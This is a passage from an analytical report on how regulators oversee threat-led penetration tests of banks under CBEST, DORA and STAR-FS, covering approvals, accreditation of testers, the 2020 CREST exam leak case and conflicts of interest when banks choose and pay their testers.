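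Accountability is divided more unevenly. A senior executive at the firm is accountable for 36 of the 40 tasks. The supervisor is accountable for two, the decision to test and the letter announcing it. If the supervisor had formally approved the attack plan and the testers then crashed the payment hub, the bank could argue that the supervisor had approved the step that caused the crash. The CBEST arrangement leaves less room for that argument.

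The matrix shouldn't be read too literally, though. It makes the firm's executive accountable even for "regulatory oversight" of the reports, but the executive can hardly be accountable for how carefully the Bank of England reads them. It also lists the supervisor as only being informed when the control team accepts the intelligence reports, although those reports can't become final until they reflect the supervisor's comments.

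### DORA's formal approvals

Under DORA the supervisor has to approve more, and the test can't proceed without its approval. The European Commission requires it to validate the opening documents and the membership of the control team. It must then approve the scope specification, the intelligence report and, together with the control team, the attack plan. The control team's leader and the test manager must both agree to any later change to the timetable, targets or flags.

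The rules apply nearly the same criterion to the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. Each document must be complete and make an effective test possible. A supervisor can therefore reject a plan that is safe but too mild to reveal anything.

The firm chooses its testers, but the supervisor can block the choice. Before signing a contract, the firm's control team must send the test managers evidence that the testing companies meet DORA's requirements. If the supervisor believes they don't, the firm cannot hire them. The control team must also revisit its risk assessment if the supervisor finds it inadequate.

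At Fernhill, the invented bank from the previous section, a CBEST supervisor would discuss the supplier scenario and the draft plan, then receive the final version, whereas a DORA supervisor would have to approve it before the testers touched Ostler's connection. If the testers wanted to switch to a different flag in the fifth week, they would need the test manager's consent.

Formal approval takes time, and the Commission wants to avoid overburdening supervisors. The preamble to its testing rules therefore limits validation to the documents and decisions that directly affect how the test runs. This may be why DORA is less strict than CBEST at the end of a test. The firm must submit its repair plan within eight weeks of being told that the test reports are complete, but the rules describe no separate approval of the plan. The supervisor does approve a summary of the findings, which includes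 an outline of the repairs.

When a bank operates in several countries, DORA puts one supervisor in charge of its test, normally the one in its home country. Authorities in the other countries concerned have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager, and the lead authority may limit how many take part. CBEST has no such lead authority, but British and foreign regulators can run a joint test if they all agree to it. If they use different frameworks, they have to agree on the process and their responsibilities before the kick-off meeting with the firm.

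### Who can stop a test

In all three schemes the tested firm has the power to halt the attack. Neither the CBEST guide nor DORA's testing rules explicitly give the supervisor the power to order a halt. This makes sense in emergencies, because the bank's own staff can see that a payment system is slowing down, while the supervisor may not hear about it until the next progress meeting.

A firm might want to stop a test because the testers are doing too well. DORA guards against this in two ways. The leader of the control team may suspend a test only in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or services at the firm or elsewhere in the financial sector. The active attack must also last at least 12 weeks, and the control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the test managers must all agree to end it. A firm that suspended its test and never resumed it would presumably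 get no attestation, the certificate that DORA requires at the end.

CBEST sets no fixed minimum length for the attack. The control team must immediately tell the supervisor about significant concerns over delays or technical problems, and the supervisor can check at the review workshop whether the testers covered the agreed scope. Both safeguards work only if the supervisor notices that the attack was cut short and is willing to insist on more testing.

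### STAR-FS, where the firm is in charge

The STAR-FS matrix gives the supervisor a role in six of its 27 tasks. The supervisor is told that the firm plans a test, and the firm consults it when drafting and accepting the scope. At the end, the supervisor receives the repair plan and a summary of the results, and it tracks the repairs. It has no role in the intelligence work, the attack or the review.

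The test itself can also be lighter. The Bank of England estimates four to six weeks for the penetration testing phase, compared with about 14 in CBEST. Two scenarios are enough, and rating the firm's defenders and its threat intelligence work is optional.

A STAR-FS test can still count as a supervisory assessment if the firm tells the supervisor about it, lets the supervisor comment on the scope and sends it the repair plan afterwards. The supervisor can therefore influence which systems the firm tests and what it repairs, but doesn't see how the testing led to those repairs.

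This leaves the firm some room to present itself well. If it disagrees with the testers' findings, it may add caveats to the reports before the supervisor receives them. Testers who suspect that the firm has manipulated the test, perhaps by leaving a vulnerable system out of scope or warning its staff, must report this to CREST, the industry body that accredits them. In CBEST they would report it to the regulators. The supervisor can ask for full copies of the STAR-FS reports, but it has to know that there is a reason to ask.

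For a small firm these risks are probably acceptable. The supervisor couldn't give every small firm the attention that a CBEST test requires, so the alternative for most of them is no supervised test. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a bank whose failure could stop other banks from making payments.

### What a test manager needs to know

Although private companies do the hacking, the authorities that run these schemes think a supervisor needs some hacking skills of its own. The Bank of England's regulatory teams include cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors, and its Sector Cyber Team produced an earlier edition of its manual, the *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2022). The European Commission wants test managers with the skills to give advice and to "challenge tester proposals".

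Judging a test still takes less skill than running one. Testers have to write or adapt malicious software that the bank's security tools won't catch, control it from outside for weeks and improvise when a route is blocked. A test manager has to be able to judge this work but not do it, just as a building inspector must know whether a beam will hold but doesn't have to be able to weld it.

Several decisions in a test do need technical judgement, however. At Fernhill the testers spend a month failing to reach the payment hub, then ask for an employee's account. The hub may be well defended, in which case the bank deserves credit and the leg-up is reasonable. Or the testers may be second-rate, or may have spent the month on one approach and missed a better one. A test manager who can't tell which is true will agree to whatever the testers suggest. The manager needs the same judgement when testers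 propose a step that might restart the hub during the working day, or when the intelligence provider describes a gang that has never attacked a bank of that kind.

Written rules only partly make up for missing experience. *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the ECB's view that guiding and performing tests using DORA's technical standards alone will be challenging. The ECB has an interest in promoting TIBER-EU, its own more detailed handbook, but its view is plausible because DORA's rules list what an attack plan must contain, and people can't learn to recognise a bad plan from a list.

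### How many people it takes

The Commission says DORA's minimum of two people for each test reflects experience under TIBER-EU. Neither the EU rules nor the Bank of England's guide sets a size for the whole team.

A rough calculation suggests that the teams can be small. Suppose an authority has to test 30 firms every three years. It would start ten tests a year, and if each took about 14 months, around 12 would be under way at any time. Assigning two people to each test would create 24 assignments. If one person could follow four tests at once, which is a guess, six people would be enough.

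Finding six such people may be harder than paying them, because banks and security companies want them too. Each country that joins faces the same problem, because national cyber teams conduct the tests with firms in their own jurisdictions. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* page lists 20 countries that have adopted the framework, including Iceland, Malta and Liechtenstein. The Commission seems to have expected shortages, since it advises authorities to keep testing apart from supervision unless they have "resources or expertise issues".

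### Why test managers shouldn't supervise the same firm

The Commission gives two reasons for that advice: the test is meant to encourage learning, and it has to stay confidential.

The Dutch central bank separated its test team from its supervisors to promote learning. A bank will speak more freely to a test manager who isn't also deciding how much capital it must hold or whether its security director is fit for the job.

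Confidentiality matters because supervisors visit banks and ask questions. A supervisor who knows that testers are inside the payment system may find it hard to hold a routine meeting about payment security with bank staff who don't. An unusually pointed question could give the test away, and avoiding the subject could look odd.

Because test managers are separate from supervisors, the person who knows the bank's history best isn't there to point out that it promised to fix the same fault two years ago. The Commission therefore wants test managers and supervisors to work closely together on the summary of findings and the repair plan, so that the supervisors interpret the results correctly. This also limits how much the bank gains from the separation. It can be candid with the test manager during the test, but its supervisor will have the main findings by the following year. The separation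 mainly protects the bank from sudden intervention in the middle of a test.

The rule is advice in the preamble, so an authority can depart from it. Sometimes one institution has to be both supervisor and test authority. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) confirms that the ECB has both roles for the euro area's significant banks, so any separation has to be between its own departments. CBEST instead puts supervisors and specialists on the same regulatory team, and the firm's usual supervision team is its first point of contact when the letter arrives. A British bank therefore has less reason to regard a CBEST test as a private learning exercise, but its supervisor can act on a serious finding straight away.

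### What an attestation certifies

A DORA test ends with an attestation. Under the wording in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority confirms that the firm took part in a test and that the test followed DORA, its technical standards and TIBER-EU. The ECB's earlier *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020) instead used the tested firm's own letterhead.

The Commission's list of what an attestation must contain is almost entirely about procedure:

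- when the test started and ended, and how many days the active attack lasted
- which critical functions were in scope, and whether any of them went untested
- which suppliers and other financial firms took part
- whether the firm used its own employees as testers
- which documents the authority examined.

The attestation doesn't list which flags the testers captured, so a bank where they captured every flag and a bank where they captured none could receive nearly identical attestations. The attestation also doesn't cover repairs, which may take another year. An authority in a second country that relies on it learns that the bank had a proper test, but would need to read the summary and the repair plan to learn whether the bank is safe. Authorities that take part in the test as observers receive both documents.

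The attestation must record whether the firm used an exception in "Article 5(3)", but Article 5 has only two paragraphs. The Commission presumably meant the exception in Article 7, which lets a firm hire providers who fall short of the normal requirements when it can't find better ones. It would be important for another authority to know whether a firm used that exception, because it affects how much the test was worth.

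### Why CBEST has no pass mark

The Bank of England's guide doesn't explain why CBEST has no pass mark, but a good reason is that the tests are designed to differ from bank to bank. One bank might face a simulated criminal gang for 12 weeks and another a simulated state attacker for 16, with different systems in scope and different amounts of help for the testers. The number of flags captured would depend heavily on those choices, so a pass mark wouldn't compare banks fairly.

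If the result decided whether a firm could carry on some part of its business, the firm would also have more reason to cheat than it already has. The Bank lists ways a firm might distort a test: excluding vulnerable systems, tipping off its security staff, altering the final reports or pressing the testers for a favourable conclusion.

Supervisors still use the test documents to judge the firm's cyber security, and they receive the ratings that the testers and the intelligence provider produce after the attack. The Bank does not allow the firm to vet these ratings before the regulator receives them, but the firm does help produce them. For the intelligence rating, the firm first scores itself and collects supporting evidence. The provider then challenges those scores at a meeting where the two agree on the final ones. This makes the scores easier to compare than flags, but they aren't wholly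 independent of the firm.

### What reaches the supervisor

The supervisor gets access to the testers' work through standard clauses that the regulators have written for banks to add to their contracts with both companies. The clauses require the bank to hand over, on request, every draft and final document the companies produce, along with the supporting information. The bank must also allow enough time for review and must not redact the reports unnecessarily.

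Access to drafts lets the supervisor see what changed. If a draft describes a serious weakness and the final version calls it minor, the supervisor can ask who wanted the change and why. The change may be innocent, as firms are allowed to correct inaccuracies in the draft. Without the draft, nobody outside the firm and its contractors would know about the change.

The Bank of England's instructions on redacting the reports are hard to reconcile. It tells control teams to share documents "unredacted (unless otherwise required)", but also requires them to remove all sensitive information from the test report, including command lines and system configuration details. The most sensible reading is that the supervisor should get a full account of the attack without the technical details. The firm initially decides which details to remove.

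Under DORA, by contrast, the test managers receive the testers' and defenders' reports, and the firm removes sensitive information if the test managers ask it to. An authority might well ask, because holding full accounts of how to break into every large bank in the country would make its files one of the most attractive targets for attackers in the financial system.

Supervisors see the least under STAR-FS. The form in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Regulator Summary* (2024) has fields for the services, systems and suppliers in scope, the executive summaries of the intelligence and test reports, and the repair plan.

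### Whether control survives the redaction

The missing details matter little for directing a test. Fernhill's supervisor doesn't need the payment hub's network address to agree the scenarios, approve a leg-up or check that the testers reached the hub. After the test, it can read that the testers used an old administrator account to release a payment, ask why nobody had closed the account and require the bank to look for others, all without knowing the account's name.

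Regulators can also see patterns across the industry in redacted reports. Firms remove details such as configurations from these reports. The regulators' 2025 review of CBEST tests still found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

Checking individual claims is harder. When Fernhill confirms that it has closed the old account, the supervisor can't verify this from the report, because it doesn't know which account Fernhill means. If Fernhill and another bank use the same faulty setting in the same remote-access product, and both have deleted the setting from their reports, the supervisor may not notice the shared weakness. A technical expert on the regulatory team could have spotted the link in the full versions. The supervisor can request supporting information under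 the contract clauses, and could also read the details at the bank's premises, as the Dutch do, but both take effort and depend on somebody suspecting a problem.

This makes the supervisor more dependent on the testers' honesty, and on hearing from them directly. It meets them at the validation workshop, at progress meetings during the attack and at the review workshop, always with the bank's control team taking part. The final debrief may be an exception, but the Bank of England's guide is inconsistent about who attends. Its main text describes a meeting between the regulator and the two companies, and its matrix gives the bank no part in it, while the minimum criteria at the back list the bank as attending. If the bank does attend, the testers have no scheduled meeting with the supervisor without their client.

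## How testers are accredited, and what accreditation misses

A supervisor that depends on testers' honesty needs a reason to trust them before they start. CBEST uses accreditation for this. Banks may hire only accredited companies, which must employ people who have passed particular examinations. The Bank of England regards accreditation partly as a safety measure, since a clumsy tester could damage a live payment system. DORA has no equivalent scheme, but it sets criteria that the tested firm checks each provider against.

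### Accrediting companies

A company first has to join CREST, which admits members separately for each discipline, such as threat intelligence or intelligence-led penetration testing. The applicant submits its policies and procedures, and CREST examines its compliance with international standards for information security and quality management, its insurance, its complaints handling and its conflict-of-interest policy. CREST also reviews the applicant's methods and experience in each discipline. The company and its certified staff sign codes of conduct. Members then go through what CREST calls a "lighter touch" renewal every year.

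CBEST accreditation comes on top of CREST membership, and the Bank of England's guide is inconsistent about who grants it. One passage describes an accreditation process that the Bank undertakes, while others call CREST the accreditation body. According to the guide, the regulators reviewed CREST's process for accrediting companies, added requirements for the finance industry and judged CREST's examinations to be adequate proof of skill. CREST publishes the register of approved companies, runs the examinations, informs the Bank of the status of people who sit the relevant ones, and handles complaints. CREST therefore seems to do most of the checking, against standards that the Bank has approved and extended, but the Bank doesn't make clear who takes the final decision on a company.

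Experience may be the hardest requirement to meet. Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming*, a marketing page from an accredited company, states that people who lead CBEST attacks need 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience and 4,000 hours testing financial institutions. At 1,700 working hours a year, 14,000 hours takes more than eight years. The company sells these tests and has no reason to understate the requirement.

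The Bank's guide gives no figure for the number of accredited companies and refers firms to CREST's register. New companies can join, and RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reports the accreditation of one independent consultancy. The word "elite" suggests that the group is small.

### The examinations

A CBEST provider must employ certified people, who sign off all its major activities and deliverables. CREST has renamed two of the three certificates since the Bank published its guide in 2024.

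| Certificate | What the holder contributes | What the candidate does in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence manager | Leads the team that researches attackers and writes the scenarios | Answers short and long questions and works through a written scenario |
| Red team manager (formerly simulated attack manager) | Manages the attack and its risks to live systems | Answers 60 multiple-choice and four long questions, then spends three hours on a written scenario |
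| Red team specialist (formerly simulated attack specialist) | Brings experience of attack techniques | Answers multiple-choice questions, works through a written scenario and spends three hours attacking a simulated network |

Each certificate costs £1,600 plus tax, according to CREST's *Certifications pricing & booking*, and CREST member companies get 30% off the specialist exam. The certificates last three years.

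The manager's exam has no practical part. Candidates receive intelligence about a target and an attacker, and they answer questions as the person running the attack. CREST marks them on leadership, law and ethics, risk management and technical knowledge. They can't use books or the internet, and they must score two-thirds in each part. The older version required 70%, but CREST has since redesigned the exam, so the lower pass mark doesn't necessarily mean a lower standard.

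The specialist's practical exam has two components. In the "assault course", candidates break into a simulated company network and need two-thirds of the marks to pass. The other component tests stealth, with software calculating the marks from how much of the candidate's activity the network's defences detected, and the pass mark is half. CREST lets candidates upload their own files beforehand, because they may need programs that get past antivirus software.

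CREST's new exam also has no prerequisites. Candidates for the older specialist exam needed a current certificate in infrastructure testing, which covers the basic skills of breaking into networks. CREST considered those skills essential for any simulated attack, and the specialist exam didn't assess them. The new exam's syllabus includes core technical skills, so it may assess some of what the certificate covered.

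### Where complaints go

A bank and its providers can refer disputes with each other to CREST. If the bank suspects that a provider has manipulated the test or its results, it must report this to CREST, which investigates. The bank alerts the regulator if a provider loses its CBEST status during the test or seems to be using underqualified staff for important work.

Under the guide, CREST therefore investigates allegations of manipulation against its own members, though the regulator may hear about them too.

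### DORA's criteria

DORA's rules don't name an accreditation body. For each test, the control team must obtain detailed CVs from the providers and copies of certificates that are appropriate under "recognised market standards". CREST's certificates would probably qualify, and others might too. The European Commission also requires providers to have insurance and minimum levels of experience.

| Requirement | Testers | Threat intelligence provider |
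|---|---|---|
| References from earlier assignments | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| Smallest team | A manager and two testers | A manager and one analyst |
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Experience of the other required members | 2 years each | 2 years |
| Earlier assignments the team has worked on, combined | At least 5 | At least 3 |

The Commission recommends more than these minimums. In the preamble, it warns firms that skill in ordinary penetration testing is not enough and that providers must be able to run intelligence-led attacks.

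One clear advantage of DORA's approach over CBEST's is that, before every test, the control team checks the particular people who will do the work. CREST checks the company when it joins and then more lightly each year. A company could keep its accreditation because of a few excellent people and send others to a particular bank, within CBEST's limits on underqualified staff.

DORA mostly counts years and assignments, which are poor measures of skill because someone can spend five years repeating the same easy test. References are also weak evidence, because the provider chooses which clients to name, and a bank that had a gentle test may be very satisfied with it. The control team has to judge all this itself, although it might hire testers under these rules only once every three years. The test manager can reject an unsuitable provider, but the ECB says test managers won't give commercial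 advice on the choice.

The exception for providers who fall short covers all these criteria, including the one on insurance. A firm that uses it must take and record measures to reduce the resulting risks. The preamble limits the exception to firms that can show no qualifying provider was available. That condition doesn't appear in the article, so its effect depends largely on whether the authority insists on it.

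### The 2020 examination case

In August 2020 CREST learned that somebody had posted hundreds of files online, some with the branding of NCC Group, a large Manchester security company and CREST member. The files included material about CREST's exams for infrastructure and web application testers. These were not the CBEST exams, but the older attack specialist exam required the infrastructure certificate, so cheating on the infrastructure exam could have helped a weak tester qualify for the attack specialist exam.

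Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021), which reproduces reporting by the technology news site The Register, says former NCC employees alleged that the company had been creating cheat sheets and walkthroughs for the exams. They also described an internal culture in which candidates saw marked copies.

CREST's chairman, who was a director at NCC Group, stepped aside, and the chief executive of another security company, Security Alliance, temporarily replaced him (Vumetric, *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal*, 2020). CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate. He had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry (Muncaster, *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, 2021). He interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern among about 400. Britain's National Cyber Security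 Centre also took part.

CREST concluded in August 2021 that, on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. One employee had discussed the exams improperly, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It found no sign that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage, and according to NCC Group (2021) there was no evidence that the company had known about or condoned the activity. Nobody established who had posted the files (PortSwigger, *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, 2021).

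NCC Group stayed in CREST because the breaches fell below the threshold for expulsion, but it had to accept new security and process requirements. CREST updated the affected exams, agreed to rewrite its non-disclosure agreements, and decided to make member companies sign declarations about their training material. According to its 2022 notes for attack exam candidates, leaked configurations would be of little use because CREST keeps revising the exams and many answers are random codes generated for each candidate. CREST's *CCRTS FAQs* mentions an anonymous reporting form and regular web searches for leaked material.

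These changes should make cheating harder, but it is difficult to know how much cheating there was. According to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), CREST did not publish the investigator's full report because it contained information he had obtained in confidence. The promise of confidentiality may well have persuaded witnesses to talk, but it also means that outsiders have to take the finding of no unfair advantage on trust. The evidence was bound to be thin after six years or more, and a candidate who passed using somebody's notes would look much like one who had studied hard. Some testers were scornful, and the Pwnie Awards, a satirical prize in the security industry, nominated the affair for "Most Epic Fail".

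The breaches took place by 2014, but CREST began to investigate only when somebody put the files online in 2020. For anyone relying on CREST's certificates, that delay is more worrying than the breaches.

### A body funded by its members

A panel from CREST's executive considered the investigator's findings and recommended what to do about NCC Group. CREST's members elect the executive, so NCC's industry peers were judging the company.

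CREST is both an accreditation body and a trade association, according to Counter Terror Business' *CREST*. These roles can conflict, because a trade association exists to help its members, while an accreditation body sometimes has to reject or expel them. CREST advertises membership as a source of sales leads and a way to stand out from "unverified providers". It also publishes guidance on threat-led testing for financial firms, which includes using the right providers and qualified people. The guidance may be sound, but it also increases demand for CREST's services.

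Ian Glover, CREST's president at the time of the NCC case, replied that every member pays the same fee regardless of size, a rule CREST chose at its founding to help avoid conflicts of interest. This is a good answer to the worry that a large member could buy lenient treatment, since losing NCC would have cost CREST no more in fees than losing a tiny consultancy. But it doesn't address the interests that members share, such as the easy renewals and mild penalties they would probably all like.

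They also have reasons to want a strict body. Their certificates would be worth little if incompetent companies were known to hold them, and a company that has worked to qualify won't want its rivals to get in easily. These incentives favour strict entry more than strict treatment of existing members. CREST's light renewals and its decision to keep NCC fit that pattern, but one case isn't enough to establish it.

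The Bank of England provides an outside check, since it doesn't depend on fees from testers and has reviewed CREST's processes. Its guide doesn't say when the review took place or how often the Bank will repeat it. The SANS Institute, a training and certification body, told Muncaster that outside boards should accredit certification bodies and audit them frequently. Brian Honan, a security consultant, wanted the industry to be able to censure companies and individuals, and even force them to stop operating, as other professions can.

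### Too few experienced testers

DORA's exception and the Bank of England's warning about delays both suggest that suitable testers are scarce, but neither the Commission nor the Bank gives figures.

If authorities across the EU designated 300 firms, testers would have to carry out about 100 tests a year. Under DORA's timetable, each test would occupy its testers for roughly four months or more, so a team that did one test at a time could complete two or three a year. About 40 teams would be enough. With DORA's smallest permitted team, they would need about 40 managers and 80 other testers.

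This is not many people for the whole EU. But the managers need at least five years' experience, and they can earn a living testing other companies or defending banks instead. New people can't gain that experience quickly, however much banks are willing to pay.

CREST has tried to increase the supply of testers. It once held its practical exams only in the UK, and AWS's *Expanding global access to cybersecurity exams with CirrusHQ and CREST* reports that CREST's new exam system supports 80 countries, up from three. CREST has also introduced a staged route to full accreditation for companies that aren't ready for it. These measures will help new people and companies enter the field, but they can't supply managers who have already led several attacks on banks.

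DORA's rules make it easier for newcomers to get that experience. Testers below the manager need only two years each, and the required earlier assignments appear to be a total for the team, so a veteran can bring in less experienced colleagues. A new company has a harder time because it needs five references before it can win the work that would earn them. It can use references from ordinary penetration tests, which is a sensible way to let new companies in but weakens the requirement.

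*CREST Urges Whole-Ecosystem Approach to Financial Cyber Resilience* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a CREST paper arguing that countries could shut out local providers by requiring the highest international accreditations before those providers have a way to earn them. The paper suggests a ten-year programme, with threat-led testing in years five to ten. This advice is more credible because CREST would gain from earlier demand for its accreditation, though the paper also promotes CREST's own programme for helping providers improve.

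A shortage of testers makes the other problems harder to fix. If only a few companies can do the work, expelling one would delay tests at several banks. A test manager who doubts a bank's chosen testers may have to choose between accepting them and waiting months for better ones.

### Certified people and weak tests

A certificate shows that somebody passed an exam within the past three years, but a bank needs to know whether a particular team will do a good job over several months. The certified manager signs off the plan and reports, while others may do much of the work in between. If those people are underqualified, CBEST relies on the bank to notice.

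The exams also differ from the job. CREST has said it deliberately enforces tight time limits in its practical exams because speed is part of what it assesses. In a real attack on a bank, patience may matter more. Fernhill's testers had to lie low for eight days after an analyst noticed them. A three-hour exam can measure how well a candidate avoids detection, but not whether she will still be careful in the ninth week. The exam network must also contain a way in, or nobody could pass, whereas Fernhill's testers could not be sure there was a way into the payment hub.

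Candidates who pass may also vary a good deal in skill. Under its older exam rules, CREST kept successful candidates' marks secret to avoid creating an unofficial hierarchy. Candidates in the newer red team exams do learn their scores, but a bank that sees only the certificate can't tell an excellent tester from one who barely passed. The bank also doesn't learn how many attempts the candidate needed. On some exams CREST allows four attempts, then another four after a six-month wait.

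Supporters of accreditation can fairly reply that it is meant to keep out people who know too little to be safe on a live payment system, not to guarantee a good test. The supervisor judges the test itself through the validation and review workshops. This division of labour is reasonable, provided that the test manager can tell whether a test found little because the system was well defended or because the testers were unimaginative.

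The explanation of accreditation in the Bank of England's guide covers exams, company processes and codes of conduct, but not performance in earlier tests. Supervisors could make accreditation more informative by using what they learn from tests. The Bank sees the work of many providers and could tell which regularly find serious weaknesses and which regularly ask for help. It would need to compare them carefully, since a provider that mostly tests well-defended banks will reach fewer flags.

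### When software does more of the attacking

CREST's exams measure what people can do largely without help from AI. The written parts are closed-book, with no internet access. In the specialist's practical exam, candidates use machines with a fixed set of tools. CREST says the machines contain everything needed to pass, and the published list of tools includes no AI assistant. Candidates can bring their own files, but the 100-megabyte limit would rule out any very capable AI model.

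Testers at work have no such restrictions. One company on CREST's online marketplace already advertises "proprietary AI-driven tooling" for its penetration tests and attack simulations. As such software takes over tasks like searching for weaknesses or writing malicious code, the certificate will be a weaker guide to the quality of an attack. A certified specialist with poor software may miss a route that a less skilled person with better software would find. DORA's criteria for choosing providers also leave out the quality of a team's tools, although they cover its experience.

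There is still a case for examining testers without AI, because somebody has to check the software's suggestions before it tries them on a live system, and a person who couldn't have carried out the attack may not see that a step will crash the payment hub. The manager's exam should keep its value longest, because it covers legal limits, risk, communication and the safe design of the programs that testers leave on a bank's machines. These matter at least as much when software chooses some of the steps.

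CREST aims to refresh the specialists' exam machines at least once a year, but certificates last three years, so a tester could be using tools in a bank that didn't exist when she took the exam. CREST could add a part in which candidates supervise an AI tool, with marks for keeping it within the agreed scope and spotting its mistakes. Until then, a test manager can ask the testers to mark in the attack plan which steps software will choose for itself, who will approve them and how quickly that person can stop the software. If the tool runs on another company's servers, the bank also needs to know what information about its weaknesses that company will receive.

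## Who chooses and pays the testers

Even a certified tester's effort may depend on who hired her. In CBEST, the bank being tested invites tenders, interviews the candidates, picks an intelligence provider and a testing company, and signs contracts with both, as the Bank of England's guide sets out. The European Commission's rules under DORA follow the same pattern. The supervisor can veto the bank's choice, but the rules give it no power to appoint a different company.

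The bank also pays the testers. Neither scheme sets a minimum fee, so testing companies can compete on price as well as skill. The supervisor directs the test, but the bank is the client of the people who supply the evidence.

### What a lenient test is worth

The company testing Fernhill, the invented bank, would like more work from the bank. The next threat-led test may be three years away, but the bank will buy ordinary penetration tests, training and advice in the meantime. The company also needs satisfied clients as references when it bids for other work.

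Testers' effort also costs money. If Fernhill's testers had given up on the payment hub after one week instead of a month, a testing company on a fixed fee would have saved three weeks of expensive labour. The hub would have looked well defended and Fernhill would have been pleased, without anyone having lied.

The risk of punishment works against this. Suppose the company would make £300,000 in profit from future work for Fernhill, and a gentle test would raise its chance of getting that work from 50% to 70%. The gentle test is then worth £60,000 to the company. If losing its accreditation would cost £3 million, a 2% chance of losing it would cancel out the gain. But if the likely penalty was new requirements costing £300,000, the chance would have to be 20%.

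These invented figures illustrate why the size of the penalty matters. NCC Group kept its CREST membership after the exam case, and a tester who stops too early is harder to catch than an employee who wrote exam notes.

Fernhill has reasons to prefer a mild test. A narrow scope is cheaper, produces fewer findings and leaves fewer repairs to explain to the supervisor. The people who choose the testers may also have a personal interest in the result, since one of them may be the security chief whose defences the testers will judge.

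A bank also has reason to want a hard test, since thieves could steal its money. A security chief who wants a bigger budget may even hope for bad results. But these incentives are weaker when others would bear the harm. If Fernhill couldn't send payments for two days, much of the loss would fall on people waiting for their wages, and the bank might not spend enough to protect them.

### What the supervisor can see

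| What might go wrong | What the supervisor can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bank leaves a weak system out of the scope | The proposed systems and the reasons for choosing them | A system that nobody has mentioned |
| The testers give up too early | Progress reports and requests for leg-ups | Routes they never tried |
| The testers play down a weakness | Changes between the draft and final reports | A weakness that never reached a draft |
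| Somebody warns the defenders | Suspiciously quick reactions | A quiet word that leaves no record |

The supervisor has the most trouble detecting omissions. It can challenge a false statement in a report, but it has to know a good deal about the bank to notice that the report leaves out a route into the payment system.

In CBEST, the bank also sees most of the work first. The intelligence provider sends its first draft to the control team and discusses it with the bank and the testers before revising it for the supervisor. The control team can comment on the testers' draft report, while the supervisor is only kept informed. The supervisor can ask for earlier drafts, but if the bank phoned the testers and asked them to leave something out, the drafts won't show it. At the review workshop, a good test manager can ask why the testers abandoned an attack route, but the testers may answer cautiously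 because the bank is in the room.

### Duties to report each other

CBEST testers must report manipulation by a bank to the regulator, and banks must report manipulation by a testing provider to CREST. But testers who report a client will probably lose that client, and other banks may hear about the report because the market is so small. The Bank of England's guide describes no protection or compensation for these testers. A bank has good reason to report testers who exaggerate their findings, but little reason to report testers who were too lenient.

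The duties therefore work best when one side gains at the other's expense, and are weakest when both gain from a gentle test and only the supervisor and the public lose. They still help an honest tester, who can answer a client's request to soften her findings by saying that she would have to report the request. The guide doesn't say how often either side has made such a report.

### Keeping conflicting jobs apart

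DORA also limits what else the providers can do for the bank. During a test, the intelligence provider's team can't help to defend the bank, for example by monitoring its network or running its helpdesk. The team also can't provide other services that might create a conflict of interest. The same limits apply to work for any of the bank's technology suppliers that are involved in the test.

The rule for testers is narrower. They can't work for an intelligence provider that also defends the bank or one of those suppliers. Read literally, this wouldn't stop a company with no intelligence business from both testing the bank and monitoring its network, although a supervisor would presumably object.

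Both rules apply only to work done "simultaneously" with the test. A company could finish testing Fernhill in June and sell it a monitoring service in July. The prospect of that sale could bias the report, because the company might flatter the client to keep its goodwill or alarm it into buying.

Testers can still influence the scenarios when their company separates them from its intelligence analysts. In CBEST, testers comment on the draft scenarios to make sure they can carry them out, and under DORA, the control team leader must consider their opinion of what is feasible. A test manager should ask whether "not feasible" means that no attacker could do it or only that these testers can't. Even when separated, both groups also share an interest in keeping the client happy.

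### When a firm tests itself

Unlike CBEST, DORA lets some firms use their own employees as testers if the authority approves. Employees already know the systems, and the firm keeps the skills it has paid for. But employees depend on the firm for their whole income, and they may have worked with the defenders or helped to build the defences.

The European Commission requires firms that use internal testers to have a written policy for managing them, including how to assess their conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two others, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in its group, for the previous 12 months. This presumably stops a firm from hiring a freelancer for one test and counting them as an internal tester. The firm must also have enough testers to run the test without weakening its normal defences. It must disclose the use of internal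 testers in the opening documents, the test report and the summary of findings.

DORA also requires an external team at least every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement by adding one consultant to its own team. Tests usually take place every three years, so a firm that hired outsiders in 2026 could use its own staff in 2029 and 2032 but would need outsiders again in 2035.

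Article 26(8) of DORA requires banks that the ECB classifies as significant to use external testers every time. Internal testing is therefore mainly an option for less significant banks and other kinds of firm, such as insurers and payment companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these safeguards changes who picks the external testers or who pays them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who picked and who paid the private auditors who measure factories' pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

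Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. The factories in the study had to hire a private company, which visited three times a year and sent its readings to the regulator. The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A company could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

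Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Factories that chose their own auditors paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could hardly have taken all the required measurements.

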